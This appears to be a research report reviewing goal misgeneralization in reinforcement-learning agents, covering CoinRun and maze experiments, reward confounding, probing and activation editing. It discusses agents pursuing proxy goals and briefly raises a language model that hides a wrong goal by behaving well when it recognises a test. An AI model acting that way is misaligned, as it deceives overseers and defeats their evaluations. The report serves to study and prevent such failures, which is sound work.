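# Does Supervising an Agent's Internal Representations Change Which Goals It Generalizes?

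## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward for some of the results of its actions. The designer chooses the reward to stand for a goal, and hopes that an agent that earns it reliably will keep pursuing that goal in new places. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged competently but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

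The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, which was the intended goal. The end of the level was a proxy, meaning something that coincided with the intended goal in training but might not later.

A designer can also train the agent with information other than reward. The game's code records where the coin is on every frame. This is privileged information, meaning it is available during training but not when the agent is in use. An extra training signal can push the agent's internal activations towards encoding the coin's position, and another might push them away from encoding a misleading cue. Both signals are forms of representation supervision because they act on the network's internals rather than on its actions. Does representation supervision change which goal the agent pursues when the coin is no longer at the end of the level?

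### Wrong goal or lost skill

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which an agent does badly in a new setting because it has stopped doing anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably, but it earns little reward out of distribution (in situations drawn differently from those in training) because it appears to optimise some reward $R'$ other than its training reward $R$.

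In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored near zero, so this agent's competence at following its partner made the outcome worse.

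The distinction matters for representation supervision for a reason given in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). An agent may plan using one learned model to predict where its actions lead and another to score the results. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but if the scoring model gives the wrong outcome the highest score, they also help the agent reach that outcome more efficiently. An extra signal that makes an agent's representation of its surroundings more accurate could do the same, so a rise in general competence is not evidence of a better goal.

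Langosco and colleagues also give the definition a formal version. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of what the agent saw and did. Two kinds of explanation compete for it: that the agent was optimising some reward, or that it was a "device", following a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Each kind is an average over candidates, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

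A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions. It misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. We can then rank the candidate goals $R$ by their posterior probability, which Bayes' rule gives as $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

They computed these quantities in a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. One policy walked to the place where the goal used to be. Its negative log-probability (lower is better) was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, giving a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised one route and did badly when started elsewhere. Its values were 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, giving a probability of only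 0.07.

Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down. In their games, they instead name a plausible proxy and check that the agent's behaviour fits it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls their definition semi-formal because it doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

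Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there. Suppose the CoinRun agent runs past the coin because its network only registers coins that sit against the end wall. Without this requirement, the 2022 definition counts that as a wrong goal rather than a perceptual failure, as long as the running looks purposeful. With it, the classification depends on how quickly the agent could learn to go for the coin. Representation supervision matters here because it acts on this sort of deficit in what the network registers.

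### Why reward leaves the goal open

Write $s$ for the state the agent has just reached, and compare two reward functions:

$$R_{\text{coin}}(s)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the agent touches the coin}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{end}}(s)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the agent reaches the right-hand end}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the states that can occur in the training levels. The coin always stands at the right-hand end there, so, treating contact with the coin and arrival at the end as one event,

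$$R_{\text{coin}}(s)=R_{\text{end}}(s)\quad\text{for every } s\in S_{\text{train}}.$$

Every training trajectory then earns the same total under both functions, so every update computed from reward is also the same. With the same seed (the random starting point of the run), training on either function produces an agent with identical weights. Training of this kind is confounded. The functions differ only on states where the coin is somewhere else, and training contains none, so neither more levels from the same generator nor a better optimiser will make the two functions produce different agents.

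Langosco and colleagues connect this with a problem in inferring rewards from behaviour. Some reward functions can't be distinguished, but this is harmless because one is a rescaled copy of the other, so the same actions are best under both in every situation. A reward for reaching the coin differs from a reward for reaching the end of the level, and the right experiment would tell them apart.

Perfect agreement is more than the problem needs. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level $\theta$ non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the true goal $R$:

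$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is expected total reward, discounted over time. Such a level gives no training signal against a perfect pursuer of the proxy, even if the two rewards differ in detail. Nor do a few distinguishing levels have to rescue matters. Scale rewards so that totals lie between 0 and 1, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels be distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels, hence at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score and $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, that policy is an acceptable end point. The theorem shows that this can happen and is silent on how often it does.

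So something other than reward determines which goal the agent learns. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of the network's parameters that perform equally well in training but differently at test. Which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases (the leanings built into its architecture and learning algorithm) and on chance, including the seed. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings reward more often along the way.

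Image classifiers have a similar problem. A classifier meant to recognise huskies may learn to recognise snow instead. This is called a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on an easy but unreliable feature and works only while the correlation in the training data holds. But a classifier doesn't pursue an outcome, and Langosco and colleagues note that goals and capabilities are hard to tell apart in that setting.

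### Where the extra signal enters

Cut a network in two at some layer. The layers before the cut are the encoder, which turns an observation $x$ into a pattern of activations $z$, the representation. The layers after it are the readout, which turns $z$ into an action or an answer:

$$z=E_{\phi}(x),\qquad \pi(a\mid x)=D_{\psi}(a\mid z).$$

The experimenter chooses where to cut the network, and a deep network has many possible places. The same division works for other outputs. For example, *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) splits a critic, the component that estimates future reward, into an encoder and a prediction head. It also trains the encoder to make its own next representation predictable.

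Representation supervision usually comes in as an auxiliary loss, an extra objective added to the main one. A small additional head with parameters $\omega$ reads $z$ and tries to predict a target, such as the coin's coordinates. The combined objective is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}(\phi,\psi)+\lambda\,L_{\text{rep}}(\phi,\omega),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss from reward or imitation, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term counts. The gradients show which parameters each term updates:

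$$\nabla_{\phi}L=\nabla_{\phi}L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\nabla_{\phi}L_{\text{rep}},\qquad \nabla_{\psi}L=\nabla_{\psi}L_{\text{task}},\qquad \nabla_{\omega}L=\lambda\nabla_{\omega}L_{\text{rep}}.$$

The task loss and the extra loss both shape the encoder, but only the task loss shapes the readout. Only the extra loss shapes the auxiliary head, which the designer can usually discard after training. The supervision therefore affects the readout only indirectly, by changing the representation it reads, while the task loss keeps fitting the readout to whatever earns reward. The extra loss doesn't penalise a readout for ignoring the coin's coordinates, and in confounded training the task loss doesn't either.

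*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective of this form for a robot policy, with a head that predicts where the gripper will next touch something. It also uses a variant in which a stop-gradient passes $z$ forward to the head but blocks the gradient of the head's loss from flowing back to the encoder, so $\nabla_{\phi}L_{\text{rep}}$ becomes zero and $L_{\text{rep}}$ trains only the head. The encoder still learns from the task loss. In this variant, the head can affect the robot's actions only if another connection carries its features back into the policy, as one does in their design.

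Auxiliary losses are older than the question about goals. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained an agent called UNREAL on a weighted sum of its ordinary loss and several extra ones, with a shared encoder. One extra head predicted from recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, and they used this prediction only for "shaping the features of the agent". They wanted faster learning, so the extra targets didn't need to carry information that the reward lacked. In the confounded CoinRun levels, a reward predictor would not help choose between goals, because a network that detects the coin and one that detects the end wall predict reward equally well. An auxiliary target can break the tie only if it somehow separates the coin from the wall, and naming it "coin position" doesn't ensure that it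 does.

### Encoding, dependence, pursuit

"Did the supervision work?" can mean several things, and they need different experiments.

1. **Encoding.** Does the supervision change what the representation contains? The usual instrument is a probe, a small model that tries to predict a fact from the frozen representation.
2. **Dependence.** Does it change what the action depends on? The experimenter has to alter a feature, in the input or inside the network, and see whether the action alters with it.
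3. **Pursuit.** Does it change which outcome the agent seeks in a new situation? Answering this takes a deconfounded test, one where the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions.

A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next. An agent might encode the coin's position perfectly and still run right wherever the coin is. Its behavior might also depend on the coin without the agent seeking it. For example, seeing a coin could make it jump, because in training a coin meant that the level was nearly over, while it still heads for the wall. Conversely, an agent might start reaching the coin in one set of test levels because the supervision changed how it moves, without any general tendency to go where coins are.

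Image classifiers can provide evidence about encoding and dependence, but pursuit applies to them only by analogy. Game agents, robots and language models that act over many steps can pursue the wrong goal.

### What counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean a pattern in behaviour, and this report does the same. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measure goals in this behavioural sense. They put a trained agent in mazes containing two objects, run 100 episodes for each pair, and count how often it reaches each object first. They define the agent's preferences as these frequencies.

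A consistent preference of this kind does not have to come from an internal goal. The post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* describes a hypothetical AI that makes people happy in training only because several unrelated drives happen to combine to produce that behavior. This AI never had a concept of happiness that it could generalize wrongly.

The behavioural definition can accommodate this, but doing so has drawbacks. One reply to the post defends the term by defining a behavioural goal as one that accurately models the system's behaviour, whatever lies underneath. In another reply, one of the researchers behind the 2022 definition admits that it is flawed in many ways, including that an agent's inner goal might concern things outside the game's state space and that extending a reward function beyond its training distribution is already dubious. Ngo and colleagues define the stronger notion,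 under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

The difference matters in practice for more capable systems. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with the wrong internal goal could behave well whenever doing so is useful to it. This is unlikely in a network that plays CoinRun but a realistic concern for a language model that can recognise a test.

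*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes an older test that psychologists use to separate goals from habits. An experimenter moves the water in a rat's maze, and if the rat stops going to the old spot after minimal training, that counts as evidence of a goal. By this standard, the CoinRun agent's relation to the coin looks like a habit, while the end of the level looks more like a goal, because the agent finds its way there through layouts it has never seen.

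Looking inside the network doesn't remove the ambiguity. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural and mechanistic methods share a problem of granularity. A mouse, for example, might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. An experimenter choosing between two named goals doesn't need to go that far, but the problem of granularity arises even in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that their agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right. Moving the coin can't distinguish these goals, because the agent would run past it under either one. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a level where the agent can reach the wall and then keep moving right.

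## Building a test that separates the intended goal from its proxies

Langosco and colleagues built that level by giving CoinRun an end wall that the agent could walk through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. "Move right" therefore describes its proxy better than "go to the wall".

The agent's critic gave its highest estimates of future reward just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually stood in training, and these estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was in view. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy from the part of the agent that picks actions, even though both use the same representation from one shared network.

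The test designer picks an intended feature and a proxy, generates training levels in which the two agree, and then changes the generator so that following one requires different actions from following the other. Everything else about the levels should stay the same, because if the change also breaks the agent's skills, the test can't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

### Four confounded games

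In 2022, Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a suite of games with program-generated levels. They trained agents on 100,000 levels per game. With less variety, an agent might memorise a few routes and then simply fail when something moved.

| Game | What held in training | Change at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin was at the right-hand end | Coin in a random reachable place | Ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
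| Maze with cheese | The cheese was in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target was a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line, no yellow line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | There were twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Gathered all the keys before opening the last chest |

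Unlike the first two games, which test whether the agent pursues an object or a place, the maze with a line tests whether it pursues a shape or a color. Its training doesn't establish which is the correct goal, so going for the yellow gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

In the keys and chests environment, the proxy is more loosely correlated with the intended goal. The agent earns reward only by opening a chest, which uses up a key. When keys are scarce, an agent that grabs every key and sometimes visits a chest does well. At test time, half the keys are useless, and collecting them delays the reward. The agent collected them anyway, and occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this proxy partly because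 keys turn up more often than rewards.

A low test score alone wouldn't show that an agent was pursuing keys. In July 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own versions of the two mazes and of keys and chests. They also measured reward on ordinary levels, to check that the agents could still play, and scored the proxy separately on the altered levels. For keys and chests, the proxy score was the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. The altered levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had more than it could use.

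### Hitting the coin by accident

An agent that only runs right will sometimes hit a coin in its way, so getting the coin doesn't show that the agent was pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but that figure may include accidental hits.

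Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with an untrained one that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The untrained agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, only 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent. They thought even this gap might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. They also watched the trained agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

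The random mover is an awkward baseline because it differs from the trained agent in two ways, being both indifferent to the coin and bad at the game. It is better to keep the same agent and make the coin invisible:

$$\Delta = P(\text{gets coin}\mid\text{coin visible})-P(\text{gets coin}\mid\text{coin invisible}).$$

The agent's skill affects both terms, so $\Delta$ comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing the coin. Shah and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022 in their own replication of CoinRun, and the two scores, averaged over ten seeds, were nearly identical. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, and their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted. The coin may therefore have attracted their agent slightly, but far too little to call it the goal. Neither comparison shows whether the network failed to detect the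 coin or detected it without acting on it.

The choice of baseline also affects how good a remedy looks. Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm for inferring what the reward might have been. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved and received no reward. ACE compared what the agent observed with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A human could pick the correct candidate by looking at an image that scored highly under each. The agent then trained on the chosen candidate for 100,000 steps and got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two candidates without asking a human, got it in 65.42%.

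The paper reports a more than four-fold improvement because 71.70% is 16.20 points above the random mover, while the standard agent was only 3.63 points above it. But if dodging explains those 3.63 points, the standard agent is the right baseline, and the gain is 12.57 points, with no meaningful ratio because the standard agent's own gain would be zero. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had also practised in levels with moved coins. Training another agent for just as long on the "reach the right" candidate would have shown how much that practice helped. The better evidence that the ACE agent's goal changed is that it turned back for the coin in the same level where the standard agent stayed at the wall.

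Tests with two objects need a baseline too. Suppose an agent heads for object A in a fraction $p$ of episodes and for object B in the rest, and that on its way it steps on the other object by accident with probability $c$. It then reaches A first in a fraction

$$q=p(1-c)+(1-p)c$$

of episodes. In a small maze where $c$ is about 0.2, $q$ can only range from 0.2 to 0.8, so an agent that reaches A first 80% of the time may be heading for A every single time. The value of 0.2 comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, who measured it by counting how often an agent crossed an invisible object on its way to a visible one.

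### Colour, shape or neither

Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated why the agent in the line maze chose the yellow gem, and found a flaw in the test that had seemed to show it preferred colour over shape. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the thin line vanish about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, but some of those choices may reflect which object was still visible.

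They redrew both objects in pure colours and put them in a 5-by-5 maze without dead ends. This also cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They began with 100 agents that had all learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their seed. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference and could still navigate well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it.

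If these agents had a general preference for colour, a green line should be no more attractive than a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the difference comes from how the image is stored. The agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green grids. During training, an agent can find the yellow line using either grid, and which one it uses depends partly on the seed. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to care about colour. When the same agent is shown a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, so it can choose the familiar shape.

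This account also predicts that agents that prefer a green line to a red line should prefer a yellow gem to a red line. In a version with plain black backgrounds they did, and one preference explained 56% of the variation in the other. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. In another batch of 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

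Colour and shape are features the experimenter uses to describe the scene, and a test that separates them may miss a third feature that the agent is using, such as brightness in the green grid. That feature can coincide with colour in one test and with shape in the next. This matters when choosing what to supervise, because training an encoder to report "line" would address the wrong problem if the agent cannot detect red objects.

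### Mapping an agent's preferences

Testing an agent on a single pair of objects gives one measurement. In May 2026 Brown and Young took hundreds of these measurements. Their agents navigated 8-by-8 mazes with randomly placed walls to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Reaching it gave a reward of +1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

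Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal chosen from the eight red or black objects. Their main analysis used these 108 agents, 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage. Another 190 agents, for a total of 298, had a distractor in at least some of their training mazes. The distractor was a second object that did not affect reward.

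For the test they added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young then asked whether each agent's choices hung together. They gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players, in which

$$P(A\text{ before }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

up to a change of scale. Twenty-four scores have to account for 276 choices, which is only possible if the agent's preferences are roughly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over all the agents and leaving out near-ties. Nothing in training called for this. An agent that had only ever had one rewarding object in its maze could have behaved erratically when it met two unfamiliar ones.

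Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. There were exceptions. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

The two-stage agents kept some of the preferences they learned in the first stage. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither feature. First-stage training could also interfere with learning the second goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, while its preference for red grew stronger.

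Brown and Young offer a simple model of why. Let $\phi_g$ list the features of goal $g$, and let $w$ be ten numbers that training changes. The value of the goal to the agent is $v_g=\phi_g\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ says how readily each feature takes up value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The model predicts that the agent will reach a lone goal with probability $e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$. Training raises $v_g$ until it hits a ceiling $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. If training runs to convergence without distractors,

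$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi_g .$$

In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn, there is no spillover and every value starts at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$ each. A red cross then starts at $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$ because it is red, which is halfway to the ceiling. Training on it splits the remaining half equally between red and cross, adding $\tfrac{1}{4\tau}$ to each. The agent finishes with red at $\tfrac{3}{4\tau}$, diamond still at $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$ and cross at $\tfrac{1}{4\tau}$. If it had trained on the red cross alone, cross would have reached $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$. The old feature keeps its value because nothing lowers it, and the new one gains little because the agent already earns most of the available reward without it.

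With 57 fitted parameters shared across all 298 agents, the model had an average prediction error of 0.151 (measured by KL divergence, where lower is better). Uniform guessing had an error of 0.368, and a version of the model that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204. When fitted only to single-stage agents, the model still predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378 for guessing. The order of the stages mattered less than the examples suggest, since a version that ignored it had an error of 0.153. In the fitted model, diamonds also gain value less readily than red does, which fits the agent that learned "red" from a red diamond.

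These findings seem to reverse the 2022 result, in which colour beat shape, but the two tests used different objects and colour schemes. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each occupy a single grid of the image, so they don't overlap the way yellow overlaps with red and green. A bigger worry is that they trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many symmetrical combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for the averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to be careful when interpreting individual agents, such as the one trained on the red diamond. All of Brown and Young's agents also used the same architecture and learning algorithm.

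If the model is roughly right, the timing of representation supervision may matter. An agent that already earns nearly full reward from a proxy has little reward left to gain from using a newly encoded feature, so supervision added late might change the representation without changing the goal. Brown and Young didn't test this.

### Changing the training levels instead

A designer who wants the agent to go for the coin can also move the coin during training. Representation supervision should be compared with this remedy, which takes very little effort in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply once 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues placed coins uniformly in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere.

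The proxy was harder to remove in the mazes. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues studied a grid game in which agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes hardly ever experienced a world without monsters, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes added a different kind of variety and solved the problem.

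In each case the experimenters knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues see knowing what to vary as the core difficulty, because a designer has to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment, and many features of the world stay fixed throughout training.

The 2022 experiments also left open how rare the distinguishing levels (those where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward) could be and still help. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied their share from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the cheese maze and in keys and chests, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the dish was the proxy, about 1% was enough to prevent it, so the 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't apply to every game.

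Their alternative has an adversary choose the levels. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

The adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is outside the corner, so the adversary keeps supplying such levels until the agent changes. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and its average reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible on any mixture of levels it later meets. Training on average reward gives no such guarantee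 when levels with the cheese outside the corner are rare.

Real adversaries are less thorough. Those that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested include PLR, which stores high-regret levels and replays them, and ACCEL, which also creates similar levels by making small edits to the stored ones. In the cheese maze, every combination they tried generalized correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, and some needed even fewer, while ordinary training needed 10%. When given exact regret values, ACCEL generalized correctly in all three games at every share down to one in 100,000. But computing those values required an algorithm that solves each level, and a designer will rarely have such an algorithm for a complicated environment.

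Without that help, the adversary estimates regret by subtracting the agent's recent average score on a level from its best score so far on that level. This works badly in keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to get a high score by chance, so the estimate misses the reward the agent is giving up. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary random training. In all three games, methods relying on estimates also failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, since an adversary can't replay a level it has never drawn. Even some of the better cheese-maze agents had individual squares where they failed to collect the cheese.

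If training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary needs another way to make them. ACCEL succeeded in this case when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, but a human chose those edits based on what might matter, which brings back the problem that Shah and colleagues raised. The method also assumes that the reward stays correct in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that a designer who can only reach non-distinguishing levels before deployment may need a different approach.

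Representation supervision is most useful in that situation. A fixed set of recorded robot demonstrations is a natural example, because a person can still label where each object was but can't move it. CoinRun is not a natural example, because the program that can report the coin's position can also move the coin.

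## Probing what the agent represents

The agent may already encode the coin's position, in which case adding a loss that trains it to predict position labels would add little to what it represents. The tests with moved and invisible coins can't show whether the agent already encodes the position, so the experimenter has to look at the activations.

### Training a probe and checking it

The usual procedure has four steps.

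1. Freeze the agent, run it through many levels, and record the activations $z$ at one layer along with the fact of interest, such as which square the coin is on.
2. Train a linear probe on some of the levels and test it on the rest. The probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score $l_k=w_k^\top z$ and picks the highest.
3. Compare its accuracy with the rate for always giving the most common answer, and with the same kind of probe trained on a control task, where the labels are meaningless.
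4. Change $z$ so that the probe gives a different answer, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the agent's action changes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of four directions or "never". Neither event would happen on many squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" could look accurate. They therefore computed a score for each of the five possible predictions, $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, and averaged the scores with equal weight. $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that kind that are right, and $R$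 is the share of true cases that it finds. A probe that always predicts "never" scores zero on all four directions, which lowers its average.

Probes trained on the raw picture of the board did far worse than probes trained on the agent's activations. This suggests that the agent had computed its future moves and that the probes were not computing them. The activation probes were also small, each with only 160 parameters and taking as input the 32 activations at one square.

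Larger probes need more suspicion. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only learn by memorising. They defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

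A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it also did nearly as well on the control's meaningless labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy.

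A control task has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in Hewitt and Liang's control, "love" always gets the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. A probe therefore does best on the control by purely memorising each word's label, which isn't much like what the real task requires.

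*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a design that transfers better to agents. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning lets the model recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

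In CoinRun, the equivalent would be to shuffle the coin labels among frames taken at the same distance from the end wall. The experimenter also has to collect the activations from levels where the coin has been moved, because in the training levels a probe could predict the coin's position perfectly from the wall's position and would score just as well on an agent that doesn't represent the coin.

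### Editing the activations

Suppose the probe passes these checks. The simplest edit for step 4 is to add the probe's own weights to the activations:

$$z'=z+w_k,\qquad w_k^\top z'=l_k+\lVert w_k\rVert^2.$$

This raises the score of answer $k$, and if the later layers use the same direction in the activations, the agent should act as though $k$ were true.

Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 Sokoban levels with a short route and a long route to the boxes. The agent normally took the short one. They added the "never" vector to squares along the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for stepping onto it. With edits at the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. A similar edit to the planned path of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.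 The same edit at the first layer had a much smaller advantage over random vectors, working 56.2% of the time compared with 31.5%.

These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal, since it still put the boxes on the targets. An edit aimed at a goal has to change where the agent ends up.

### Encoded but not used

The editing step is necessary because networks encode plenty of information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. When they trained the same architecture on an equal amount of mixed data, the probe's accuracy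 was 82.9%.

Most of this information came from the word vectors used to initialise the networks. With random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 61% for the same architecture. Probes could also recover a property at well above chance in artificial tasks where that property was pure noise.

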